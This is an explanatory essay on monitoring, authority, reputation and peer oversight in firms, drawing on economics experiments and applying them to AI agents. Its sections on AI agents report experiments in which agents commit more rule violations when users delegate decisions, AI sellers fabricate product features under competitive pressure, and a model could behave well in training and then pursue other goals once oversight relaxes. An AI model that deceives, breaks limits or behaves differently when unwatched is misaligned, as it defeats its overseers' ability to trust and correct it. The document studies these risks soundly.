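Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld measured the side effects of control in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). An agent received 120 points and chose how many to give up. The principal got two points for each one given up and the agent got nothing back, so a selfish agent would give none. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the agent free or impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version of the game. Agents stated how much they would give in each case, and each pair played once.

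| Available minimum | Average given when principals imposed it | Average given when agents were free | Principals who imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 | 26% |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 | 29% |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 48% |

Requiring agents to give at least 5 cut the principal's average income in half, and even a minimum of 20 earned the principal no more than setting no minimum. Most of the agents who gave less said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. Agents gave more when the experimenters imposed a minimum of 10 than when a principal chose it, so they reacted more to the principal's decision than to the limit.

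The averages combine two kinds of agent. Suppose selfish agents give nothing when free to choose and 10 points when required to give at least 10, while generous agents give 30 when free to choose and 20 under the same requirement. The minimum then adds 10 points for each selfish agent and removes 10 for each generous one, so it raises the total if more than half the agents are selfish. The same rule can therefore raise output in one firm and lower it in another, depending on the mix of agents.

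Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) replicated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 participants. The results largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but these were usually too small to cancel the benefit of control. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *The Hidden Costs of Control*, lists the outcome as mixed.

Schnedler and Vadovic, in *Legitimacy of Control* (2011), found that the hidden costs of control disappeared when the control didn't single out one agent, or when it protected something the principal already owned. Bruno Frey had predicted in 1993 that monitoring would do more damage in personal relationships than in distant ones. Dickinson and Villeval (2008) found support for this, although monitoring mostly made people in their experiment work harder. A company that has software sample 5% of everyone's invoices for review therefore probably risks less resentment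 than a manager who decides to go through one clerk's files.

Pay can have a similar side effect. In a gift-exchange experiment, an employer offers a wage and the worker then chooses how much effort, if any, to give in return. *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* (2025) reports that explicit incentives displaced some of this voluntary effort. This supports Holmström and Milgrom's warning about strong bonuses and gives the company another reason to pay clerks a salary for work it can't measure.

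### Monitoring in real workplaces

*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) tested monitoring on employees doing their ordinary jobs, rather than on students in a laboratory who play for small sums and never meet the principal again. The employees asked for donations by phone and earned more when they recorded more pledges, so they could gain by recording false ones. The employer called back some of the supposed donors to check. For the experiment, it secretly varied how many of the false pledges it reported to the call centres, which changed how closely employees seemed to be monitored.

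A significant fraction of employees cheated more when monitoring seemed to fall, as Becker's model predicts, but a substantial share didn't respond at all. Employees who thought the employer treated them badly were more likely to exploit the apparent drop. This fits Ghoshal and Moran's view that attachment to the firm restrains cheating, although people inclined to cheat may also be quicker to call their employer unfair. The results also support Williamson, since some employees did cheat and the company could not easily have identified them in advance.

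Broader evidence comes from electronic monitoring, such as recorded calls, logged keystrokes and tracked locations. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples totaling 23,461 workers. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and monitoring increased stress whatever form it took. Workers had better attitudes when employers were open about the monitoring and kept it less invasive. An earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, reported that monitoring without a stated purpose did not improve performance.

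Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) reached nearly the same result from 70 samples. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with performance, 0.11 with stress, and 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting time or damaging property. Even the largest of these correlations is weak, accounting for only about 1% of the differences in stress between workers.

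An average near zero can hide gains and losses that offset each other. In an experiment by Aiello and Kolb (1995), monitoring raised the output of skilled data-entry workers and lowered that of less skilled ones. How supervisors use the data also matters. *The Invisible Eye?* (Bhave, 2014) reports from field studies in call centres that employees who were assessed more often handled calls better. Frequent assessment may have given them useful feedback. Supervisors may also have assessed their better employees more often, or employers may have introduced monitoring where performance was already poor, so correlations from workplaces don't reliably show what a change in monitoring would do.

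Watching can also lower output by discouraging improvements. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein studied a large mobile phone factory in China where managers could see every production line. Workers had found faster methods but hid them from managers, because it was easier to follow the rules than to explain breaking them. When Bernstein hung curtains around some of the lines, their output rose by 10 to 15%. The curtains hid the workers' methods from managers, but the workers could still see one another and the factory still counted and tested the phones.

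### Formal and real authority

Bernstein's workers kept quiet about what they knew. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explain why an agent may never acquire such knowledge. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. When a manager signs whatever her expert recommends, she has formal authority and the expert has real authority. By that definition, Claude Code's users had formal authority over the agent's commands but left most of the real authority with the agent by approving 93% of them.

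Suppose the company's buyer is looking for a new supplier and her manager has the final say. Some suppliers would be disastrous, so someone who knows nothing about them won't choose one at random. The manager's favourite would be worth 100 to the company. The buyer's favourite would be worth 80, but it is easier to deal with.

1. With probability *E*, the manager does enough research to find her own favourite. She then chooses it, whatever the buyer has found.
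2. Otherwise she accepts the buyer's recommendation, if there is one. The buyer has found her favourite with probability *e*.
3. The company's average gain is therefore 100 × E + 80 × (1 − E) × e.
4. The buyer's research benefits her only when the manager hasn't done her own, so she does less of it as E rises. If getting her way is worth *b* to her and research costs her b × e² / 2, she stops at e = 1 − E.

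| Manager informed | Buyer informed | Average gain before the cost of research |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80 |
| 20% | 80% | 71.2 |
| 40% | 60% | 68.8 |
| 60% | 40% | 72.8 |
| 100% | 0% | 100 |

A manager who looks into 40% of the decisions does worse than one who looks into none, even before counting the time she spends. She improves the decisions she looks into, but she loses more because the buyer does less research. She does best by investigating every decision, if she can, but then she doesn't need a buyer.

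A manager's promise not to interfere doesn't solve the problem, because once she knows of a better supplier she gains by overruling the buyer, and the buyer knows this. The company can instead give the buyer the formal right to decide. The buyer's research is then wasted only to the extent that the manager's choice would have satisfied the buyer anyway. If the manager's favourite is worth half as much to the buyer as the buyer's own, the buyer does research until the chance of being informed, e, reaches 1 − 0.5 × E, where E is the manager's chance of being informed. With the manager still informed 40% of the time, the buyer is informed 80% of the time, and the average gain rises from 68.8 to 72.

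Overloading the manager has a similar effect. If she supervises so many buyers that she can rarely study a decision, they can expect their own research to count. Aghion and Tirole therefore give a reason for a wide span of control besides saving on salaries. Urgent decisions also shift real authority to the agent, because the manager has no time to study them herself.

The result depends on how closely the two sides agree. If the buyer's favourite were worth only 20 to the company, more research by her would gain the company little, and the manager should keep the decision. But people seem to keep decisions too often. In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Fehr, Herz and Wilkening had people play a version of this game, and many in the manager's role kept the decision when delegating would have earned them more. Many subordinates also did less research than their own payoffs justified, so the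 loss of initiative was larger than the theory predicts.

### What carries over to AI agents

Resentment would carry over to AI agents only if they react to control as Falk and Kosfeld's participants did. Researchers have published little on this. Most recent experiments use the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the amount grows on the way, and the receiver decides how much to return. These experiments show whether a language model rewards good treatment, but don't test how it reacts to a supervisor's checks. *M3-BENCH* (2026) comes closer. Its social tests for AI agents include a gift-exchange game, in which an employer sets a wage from 0 to 10 and may see only part of the worker's effort. However, the employer can't choose whether to control the worker or leave them free.

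In trust games, models respond to how the other player has treated them, though in odd ways. *Social Priors* (2026) trained versions of a model on descriptions of AI users as either prosocial or antisocial, and gave each version $10 that it could send to the other player. After three exchanges in which the other player had exploited them, both versions sent nothing. After ten, the prosocial version sent $4.30, although a person would be unlikely to become more generous after being exploited more. After ten fair exchanges, the antisocial version sent $7.30 to an unspecified person but only $3.70 to a user of an AI assistant.

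Such responses may reflect what a model expects of its partner more than how it feels. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) estimated how trustworthy models expect a stranger to be, and this estimate helped predict how GPT-4.1 responded to a partner's past conduct. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) reports that attempts to build rapport made a DeepSeek model invest less when the stakes were higher. A company therefore has no good reason to assume that an AI agent will work harder when given freedom or less hard when closely supervised.

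The most relevant experiment on supervision suggests the opposite. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) compared how often agents committed violations under four kinds of simulated user, in a setup that pressed them to continue until they finished the task. The agents ran on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-20b, with 32 runs for each entry in the table. In half the runs, an extra instruction told the agent to document its work, including the basis for each decision.

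| User | Violations without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 28.1% | 6.2% |
| Assenting | 21.9% | 3.1% |
| Delegating | 65.6% | 31.2% |
| Questioning | 12.5% | 6.2% |

The agents behaved worst under a user who left decisions to them, and best under one who asked questions. The silent and questioning users differed by only five runs out of 32, which could be chance, but behaviour under the delegating user was clearly worse. Stewardship theory predicts the reverse for a person who identifies with the organisation. Perhaps the agents took delegation as permission to do whatever finished the job. If so, an invoice company that hands its agents a decision should also restate the limits on it, and the instruction to give reasons seems easy to add.

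Control can also affect an agent that feels no resentment, because the agent can infer from a required minimum what the principal will accept. If the company announces that it checks whether an agent opened two documents per invoice, an agent that used to open four when something looked odd may settle for two. Vaid's experiment offers some evidence of this, since adding one sentence about what the system would accept made cheating far more common. To find out whether observation itself changes conduct, the company would have to separate it from other cues. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) provides a useful design, in which one group of models is told that researchers are monitoring them and another is told that researchers are the audience but are not monitoring.

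An agent that responds to the value of its research can lose initiative even if it has no feelings. Malenfant shows that some models respond this way. In the full version of the game, GPT-5.6 Sol paid to look for the hidden danger 98.9% of the time when looking cost 0.15, and 4.4% of the time when it cost 0.40. Claude Opus 4.8 always looked when it was free, but looked 13.3% of the time at 0.40, and its pairs' success rate fell from 93.3% to zero. Malenfant varied the cost of information instead of the chance that a supervisor would overrule the agent, but both change how the benefit of research compares with its cost.

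A company that trains its own agents could cause this problem by accident. Suppose clerks correct the agent's invoices and the company then scores the corrected result. When a clerk fixes an invoice, the agent gets the same score whether it investigated or guessed, so training gives it less reason to investigate. The company can avoid this by scoring what the agent submitted, using the separate record of submissions that also guards against masking. If the company rents a model and doesn't train it, overruling the agent doesn't have this effect on later sessions. Within a long session, though, the agent may notice that its recommendations are always overruled and stop working on them.

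Interruptions add costs even if they don't change the agent's motives. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) tested programs that watch an AI agent and sometimes tell it to verify its work or change course. Across 21 tasks, these programs raised costs without raising the success rate. One, called Jev, asked for verification about once every two attempts and raised costs by 19%. A small language model in the same role asked 1.3 times per attempt and raised costs by 47%. Less than half of Jev's extra cost came after its first request for verification. The rest came from longer runs, which averaged 16.0 steps instead of 13.3, probably because Jev's other messages led the agent to investigate. The agent nearly always succeeded on easy tasks anyway and nearly always failed on hard ones, so interruptions could only have helped on the few tasks in between.

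## Repeated dealing and reputation

An agent that hopes for more work from the same principal has a reason to behave well now, even on work that nobody will check. Economists model this as a repeated game, in which the same parties deal with each other many times and can respond to what happened before.

### When future business keeps an agent honest

Suppose the invoice company hires an outside bookkeeper month by month. The work is worth *v* a month more to him than what he could earn elsewhere. He would gain *g* by cheating once. The company would find out with probability *p*, and would then never hire him again. Let δ be the weight he puts on next month's income compared with this month's. It is below 1 because he is impatient and because the work might end anyway.

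1. Next month's work is worth δ × v to him today, the month after that δ² × v, and so on. The whole future adds up to δ / (1 − δ) × v.
2. If he cheats, he loses that future with probability p.
3. He therefore stays honest when

g ≤ p × δ / (1 − δ) × v

This is the deterrence condition again, with lost business as the sanction. If cheating gains the bookkeeper 30, the work is worth 10 a month to him and δ is 0.9, his future with the company is worth 9 × 10 = 90, so the company has to detect cheating at least one time in three. The same condition deters a bookkeeper who plans to cheat every month until he is caught.

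| Weight on next month (δ) | Value of future business | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 990 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 190 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 23 | impossible |

The value *v* is an agency rent, which gives the bookkeeper something to lose just as the wage premium did for the clerk.

A known end date can remove the incentive to be honest. If the work ends after December, the bookkeeper has no reason to be honest then. A company that foresees this won't hire him for December, which makes November the last month, and the same reasoning then applies to November.

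Slow discovery also weakens the threat. If he would lose the work only from the sixth month after cheating, what he stands to lose is worth 53 to him today instead of 90, and the company has to detect 56% of breaches to deter him. If discovery takes a year, what he stands to lose is worth 28, and even certain discovery wouldn't deter him.

### Honest agents punished by mistake

The example so far assumes that the company never dismisses an honest bookkeeper. Suppose instead that in 5% of months it wrongly concludes that he has cheated. Mistakes alone would then end an honest relationship after 20 months on average, so his future with the company is worth only 62. Cheating also adds less to his risk of dismissal, which is already 5% when he is honest. The company now has to detect 53% of breaches instead of 33%.

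The company could punish less harshly, for example by suspending the bookkeeper for six months. He would then lose less whether he was innocent or guilty. The suspension would cost him 42, so the company would have to detect 71% of breaches even if it made no mistakes.

Mistakes can do more damage when both sides retaliate. A player using tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for repeated games, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. If both players use this strategy and one defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and they can go on punishing each other for many rounds.

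### Checking less as trust grows

Tit-for-tat also requires a player to check the partner every round. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, studied what happens when checking lowers players' payoffs and they can check less often. They treat trust as reduced checking, which is narrower than Mayer and colleagues' definition but easier to observe.

In their model, two players meet for about 50 rounds. They earn 1 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Finding out what the partner really did costs 0.25. Each player follows one of five strategies:

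- always cooperate;
- always defect;
- play tit-for-tat, checking every round;
- play tit-for-tat until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber the others by three, then cooperate and check only one round in four, returning to tit-for-tat if a check finds a defection (the "truster");
- cooperate until that same threshold, then defect (the "exploiter").

Players in a population of 100 tend to copy whoever earns more, and the researchers calculated how often each strategy prevails in the long run.

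With an honest partner, the truster strategy makes about 15 checks in 50 rounds, while tit-for-tat makes 50. Because it checks less, the truster is the most common strategy as long as each check lowers the payoff by no more than about 0.3. When each check lowers it by much more than that, constant defection becomes the most common.

The truster does best in long relationships with moderate stakes. In relationships of 20 rounds, it loses to constant defection when the stakes are tiny, because checking reduces its payoff by more than cooperation adds. When the stakes are huge, it loses to the exploiter, because it has too few rounds to recover what the exploiter takes.

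The truster also has to keep checking. An exploiter gets away with about four rounds of cheating if the truster checks one round in four, and about 21 if it checks one in 25. Where checking took little effort, such careless trust led to less cooperation than having no trusting strategies.

The model assumes that the exploiter knows exactly when its partner will start checking less often, which Han and colleagues call the worst case. It also assumes, more optimistically, that a check always reveals the truth. The invoice company could copy the truster's strategy by opening all of a new agent's files at first and a random share later. That share should never fall to zero, and the company shouldn't tell the agent when the change will happen.

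Checking less has another benefit when players make mistakes, according to *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025). The truster rarely checks, so it misses most accidental defections and doesn't retaliate. In the same kind of game, trusting strategies raised cooperation most when players made mistakes 2 to 3% of the time. Perret and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who had to pay for information about a partner bought less of it, especially in later rounds, much as the truster does. They compare the exploiter to an AI system that behaves well in training and pursues other goals once oversight relaxes.

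*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the users and developers of AI systems. Users can check, trust or stay away, and a developer can add 0.5 to its payoff by making its product unsafe. In one set of simulations, the penalty for an unsafe product was only 0.1, but developers still settled on safe products when checking reduced a user's payoff only slightly. When checking reduced it by 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles, as users relaxed and developers took advantage. When the reduction was 1, users stopped checking, developers stopped making safe products, and users then stayed away.

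Checks that took little effort therefore substituted for a penalty in these simulations. But Bashir and colleagues show that a market in which everyone adopts AI without checking stays safe only if the penalty exceeds what developers save by cutting corners. Users who have stopped checking depend on someone else to impose that penalty.

### The Maghribi traders

A principal's threat is stronger if other principals join in. Suppose the bookkeeper has five similar clients and would lose them all for cheating one. His future business is then worth 450 instead of 90, and a detection probability of 7% is enough to deter him.

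The best-known historical example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) might send goods to an agent in Palermo, who could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, the economist Avner Greif (1989) used letters preserved in a Cairo synagogue to argue that the traders formed a coalition whose members hired only other members, and that none would hire an agent who had cheated any of them.

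*Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif, 1993) uses a model to explain why a merchant who had lost nothing to a cheat would still refuse to hire him. An agent with a clean record expects plenty of future work, so a modest payment is enough to keep him honest. A known cheat expects little work and has less to lose, so he would have to be paid more. Each merchant therefore prefers the agent with the clean record out of self-interest.

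Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, reexamined the published letters and rejected this account. They found that Maghribi traders registered partnerships in court, sued one another and worked with Muslim partners, whom the coalition could not have punished. News also travelled slowly. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Traders often disputed what they heard, and one merchant in Palermo entered a partnership despite the rumours about his partner. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition at work.

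Greif (2008) replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* that legal matters take up less than 1% of the documents' content. The documents reflect thousands of agency relations, about 75% of them without a legal contract, but include fewer than six court documents that might concern a dispute with an agent.

These counts make it hard to believe that the traders relied mainly on courts to enforce agreements, although the threat of a lawsuit can matter even if few people sue. But the counts don't show that the whole group punished cheats, because there would be just as few court cases if each merchant simply stopped dealing with agents who had cheated him. In the published version of their article, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce agreements informally. The example is therefore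 good evidence that the prospect of future business can support long-distance trade, but weaker evidence for a boycott by the whole community.

### Cheap pseudonyms

A bad reputation is useless if the agent can drop it. Friedman and Resnick studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), during the early years of online trading, when a banned user could return with a new email address.

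In one model, strangers meet at random and can see everything done under each other's current name. If names are fixed, people can cooperate almost all the time by punishing only those who misbehaved in the previous round. If people can change names freely, a cheater can take a new one and pass for a newcomer. The group could still deter cheating if everyone stopped cooperating permanently once anyone cheated, but then a single accident or troublemaker would end cooperation for everyone.

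A more robust solution is to treat newcomers badly. Established members sometimes take advantage of newcomers, who put up with it until they have a record of their own. These "dues" make a good name worth keeping. An eBay seller, for example, might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but send them to an established buyer at once.

Dues also burden honest newcomers. Suppose the bookkeeper can return under a new name, and the company detects half of all breaches. To deter him from cheating for a gain of 30, the company would have to make every new bookkeeper work 11 months without earning the usual 10 a month. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes, no arrangement can do significantly better than dues as long as new names are free. In their model, the loss from dues is modest, at about 5% of the possible gains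 if a tenth of the members leave each period.

Charging a fee for each name has a similar effect, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out poor but honest members. Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. A trusted intermediary certifies one name per person for each marketplace, using encryption that prevents it from learning which name belongs to whom. Members can still use uncertified names, but others will treat them with suspicion.

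### Agents that can be copied or changed

New names are even easier to get for AI agents, because an operator whose agent has a bad record can delete it and start the same model under another name. Giving each agent a permanent identifier wouldn't help, because the operator can make as many agents as it likes. The identifier has to belong to the person or company that runs them. A dishonest operator may still be able to register a new company, so a customer might also ask for a bond.

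The opposite problem arises when the name stays the same but the agent changes. A supplier can retrain its model, replace it or rewrite its instructions while customers keep relying on the old record. It can also earn a good name with an expensive model and then quietly switch to a cheaper one. Friedman and Resnick mention related work by the economist Steven Tadelis, in which skilled traders can sell their names to less skilled ones. Customers then learn less from a name, though they still learn something.

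The invoice company should therefore organise its records by model version, instructions and tools as well as by the agent's name. After a substantial change, it should go back to opening most files, as it would with a new agent. How well an old record predicts a changed agent's behaviour is partly a statistical question.

Copies of an agent that run at the same time share a reputation, which makes them easier to catch as a group. If 100 copies each take the same shortcut on one invoice and clerks check a random 5% of the files, the clerks have a 99% chance of opening at least one bad file. The operator then risks losing the business of all 100 copies.

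The session of the copy that takes the shortcut, however, may end within minutes, so that copy's own δ in the repeated-game condition is close to zero. The loss of future business, like a fine, can affect what the copy does only through its instructions or training.

### Experiments with reputation among AI agents

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reputation helps AI agents cooperate. Twenty agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, played three games. In the first, agents chose to cooperate or defect, as in Han and colleagues' game. In the second, they chose whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, an investor gave money to a trustee, who could share the proceeds as promised or keep more.

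The instructions made some agents public-spirited and others selfish. After each meeting, an agent described its partner, gave a score from −1 to 1, updated a description of its own standing, and decided whether to deal with that partner again. It could also gossip to others. The researchers then removed parts of this system. The table gives average cooperation over the last five rounds of five runs.

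| | Cooperation game | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation made a very large difference, and gossip added little. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, so it would have done little to expose cheats. Cooperative agents also formed clusters and cut off agents with bad reputations.

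But the design doesn't show why the agents cooperated. They may have cooperated to keep their partners, as the theory of repeated games predicts. Or it may have been because the system repeatedly prompted them to describe how others saw them, which could lead a language model to behave well even if it had no partners to lose. Ren and colleagues removed both kinds of description together, so their results can't separate these explanations.

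Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to doing so in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. They built simulated markets from real product catalogues, in which 30 AI sellers wrote their own listings. Each seller saw some of a product's true features and could add others. Even when told to be honest, models under competitive pressure made up 63 to 80% of the features they added.

The platform could see complaints but not which claims were false, and about 5% of satisfied buyers complained by mistake. The researchers designed a rule that lowered a seller's rating, and therefore sales, only when complaints exceeded about 7.5%. Above that level, the penalty grew with the seller's rating, because buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less and so report fewer of their lies. For the same excess of complaints, a seller with a perfect rating lost about 4.6 times as much as one with the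 lowest rating.

The tolerance stopped the rule from punishing honest sellers by mistake. They kept all of their sales, compared with 89% without the tolerance, 91% under a strong flat penalty and 96% under three established rating methods. The tolerance also left little room for abuse. Sellers told to lie just enough to stay within the limit misjudged it and fabricated 47 to 77% of their additions.

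Losing sales alone did almost nothing to make the sellers more honest. They changed only when a fall in their rating also triggered a short note telling them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have hurt either. When the note stayed in memory, the share of false additions fell by 57 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B and 62 for Llama 3.3 70B, the two models that lied most, and by 17 for GPT-4.1 mini and 34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a lasting note, sellers went back to lying once their ratings recovered.

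Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, since the sellers lied freely when lying carried no penalty. That is doubtful, because they also report that sellers became honest even without a penalty when the note appeared in every round. The wording of the note may therefore explain much of the change. All four models are now old, and newer ones may connect a lost sale to their own conduct without a reminder.

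The ratings still protected buyers from sellers that kept lying, because sales moved to sellers with better ratings. The invoice company can use reputation the same way with agents that don't care about theirs, by sending its invoices to whichever agent has the better record.

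## Groups that monitor themselves

A bad reputation can spread only if somebody first notices the bad conduct, and an agent's colleagues are often best placed to do so. In peer monitoring, agents of similar standing check one another. Some groups have kept this going for centuries, although many economists expected it to fail because watching a colleague takes effort and reporting one causes bad feeling, while the whole group shares the benefit.

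### Ostrom's irrigators

Pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals are commons, meaning resources that many people use and that each of them can deplete. *Governing the Commons*, by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990), describes communities that managed their commons successfully for hundreds of years without handing them over to the state or a private owner. Theorists had argued that users would ruin a commons without such a takeover. In all the lasting cases, the users put time and money into monitoring and penalties, and they did the monitoring themselves or hired people who answered to them. Ostrom concluded that reputation and shared norms had not been enough, because otherwise the users would not have needed the monitoring and penalties.

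One of her cases is the farmland around the Spanish city of Valencia, where farmers have shared the water of the Turia river for at least 550 years. In 1435, 84 farmers from two canals met in a monastery to approve written rules. When water is low, the farmers along each channel take it in a fixed order. Each may take as much as his crops need, but a farmer who isn't ready when the water arrives has to wait for the next round. The farmers on each canal elect an official called the syndic, who must farm land on that canal and whose guards patrol the canal.

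Ostrom listed eight principles that her lasting cases had in common:

| Principle | In Valencia |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | The right to water belongs to particular plots of land |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match benefits to contributions | Different rules apply in plenty, low water and drought, and those who get the most water pay the highest fees |
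| Most users can help change the rules | Farmers meet every two or three years to elect officials, and have long revised their own rules |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Guards answer to the elected syndic, and farmers watch the guards and one another |
| Penalties start low and rise | Fines depend on the offence and probably on the farmer's means |
| Disputes are quick and cheap to settle | A court of syndics meets every Thursday outside the cathedral and decides at once, without lawyers |
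| The state accepts the users' right to organise | The farmers' autonomy was well established before a centralised monarchy came to dominate Spain |
| Large systems have several layers | Seven canals govern themselves, and their syndics meet to coordinate |

Two books of fines survive from Castellón, which ran its canals in much the same way. They record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Ostrom estimates that some 1,000 households each had about 25 chances a year to take water illegally. The books record about 200 thefts out of those 25,000 chances, a rate of 0.8%. Some thefts must have gone unseen, but even if the true number were four times as high, farmers would have obeyed the rules about 97% of the time.

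The fines were a few pennies at most, which seems inconsistent with the deterrence condition, because a small chance of paying one can't outweigh the value of a crop in a dry year. Ostrom's explanation is that most people will follow a rule as long as they believe others are following it too, which she calls "quasi-voluntary compliance", a term from Margaret Levi. Catching a thief stops the theft, damages his reputation and shows him that others would be caught as well. A heavy fine on a farmer who stole once to save his crop might only make him resentful. But for persistent offenders in the Japanese villages Ostrom studied, penalties could rise as far as banishment.

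She also explains why users bother to monitor. In Valencia it takes almost no extra effort, because the next farmer in line is already waiting at his gate for the water. Monitors can also be rewarded. In Castellón the accuser kept a third of the fine, and the guards who patrolled the commons in the Japanese villages could demand cash and sake from trespassers. Monitoring is also useful to a farmer who obeys only if others do, because he needs to know whether they do. In the inspection game, a clerk whose check found nothing had wasted the effort, but this farmer learns from such a check that he can keep obeying without being taken advantage of.

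### Testing the principles

Ostrom called her list speculative. She had drawn it from communities that had lasted, and failed communities might have had the same features. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, went through 91 later studies and coded 77 cases, both successes and failures. For each principle they used the cases that gave enough information. The results for monitoring were:

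| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors present | 32 | 10 |
| No monitors | 3 | 18 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 | 1 |
| Monitors do not answer to users | 2 | 8 |

Accountable monitors had the strongest support of any principle, with almost 12 cases in favour for each one against. The ratio was 3.8 to 1 for having monitors of any kind, 2.3 to 1 for graduated penalties and 2 to 1 for nested layers of organisation. Two forests in Nepal illustrate the difference between accountable and unaccountable monitors. In one, villagers hired, paid and supervised two guards. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, the villagers had no say over their work, and people were starting to take too much wood.

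These numbers probably overstate how much the principles help. The same researcher usually judged both a community's rules and its success, and may have looked harder for good rules where things were going well. The state of a resource can also affect which rules a community adopts. A study of 95 Indian forests cited by Cox and colleagues found guards where the forest was in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired them after seeing the damage. Critics also object to particular principles. In one district of Zimbabwe, people preferred to spend their time negotiating agreement over water rather than punishing anyone. Still, only one of the 28 cases with accountable monitors failed, which is hard to explain by these problems alone.

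### Does a team need an owner?

A Valencian farmer can see whether his neighbour's gate is open, but in much teamwork it is harder to tell who did what. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz built a theory of the firm on this problem in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). Their example is two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Nobody can tell from the total weight loaded how hard each man lifted, so either can slack and leave the other worse off.

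The team can appoint a monitor, but the monitor may slack too. Alchian and Demsetz argued that the monitor should therefore keep whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. The monitor then gains every dollar saved by preventing slacking, and so needs no supervision. The monitor must also be able to hire and dismiss members and to sell the position. Someone with these rights is, in effect, the owner of an ordinary firm. Alchian and Demsetz expected profit-sharing among workers to suit only small teams, because a worker in a large team bears little of the loss from her own slacking.

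The plywood cooperatives of the American Pacific Northwest fit Alchian and Demsetz's theory poorly. From the 1920s onwards, workers there bought shares in mills, elected the directors and mostly paid themselves equally. Many of the mills had well over 100 workers. Under the theory, they should have needed a lot of supervision or suffered a lot of slacking. Edward Greenberg reported in *Workplace Democracy* (1986) that they typically had one or two supervisors per shift, while conventional mills had six or seven. A manager at a mill that had given up cooperative ownership told him that it now needed more foremen because the worker-owners used to supervise themselves.

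This doesn't seem to have reduced the cooperatives' output. *Participation and Productivity* (Ben Craig and John Pencavel, 1995) estimates that they produced between 6% and 14% more than conventional mills from the same inputs. People who put their savings into a mill may be unusually committed workers, so the same form of ownership might raise productivity less in a workforce picked at random. The cooperatives also kept some supervisors and usually hired a professional manager, but they show that a large team can work well without an owner whose income is the surplus.

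### Peer pressure and who applies it

A one-hundredth share of the profits is a weak reason to work hard, so something else must have motivated the plywood workers. Eugene Kandel and Edward Lazear's *Peer Pressure and Partnerships* (1992) adds the opinion of colleagues to the standard model. A simple version resembles the buyer's linear contract, and effort *e* still costs c × e² / 2, but a team of *n* people shares the output equally.

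1. A worker whose share is 1 / n stops at e = 1 / (n × c). In a team of ten, that is a tenth of 1 / c, the effort that is best for the team.
2. Suppose that her colleagues' disapproval costs her *k* for each unit of effort she holds back. She now works until e = (1 / n + k) / c.
3. She makes the best effort when k = 1 − 1 / n, or 0.9 in a team of ten.

Kandel and Lazear distinguish guilt, which a worker feels even if nobody sees her slack, from shame, which she feels only if somebody does. Guilt works without monitoring, so a firm may find it worthwhile to spend money building loyalty in new recruits. Kandel and Lazear also point out that pressure is unpleasant. A team under heavy pressure may produce more and still be worse off.

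But somebody has to apply the pressure. Suppose that challenging a slacking colleague adds 10 units to a team's output, which the members share equally, and that the time and awkwardness are a burden to the clerk who does it equal to 2 units. In a team of ten her share of the gain is only 1, so she says nothing, even though the team would be better off by 8 overall. In a team of four her share is 2.5, so she speaks up. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem, because people free-ride on the policing as well as on the work. The irrigators largely avoid it because the farmer who watches is the one who gets the water.

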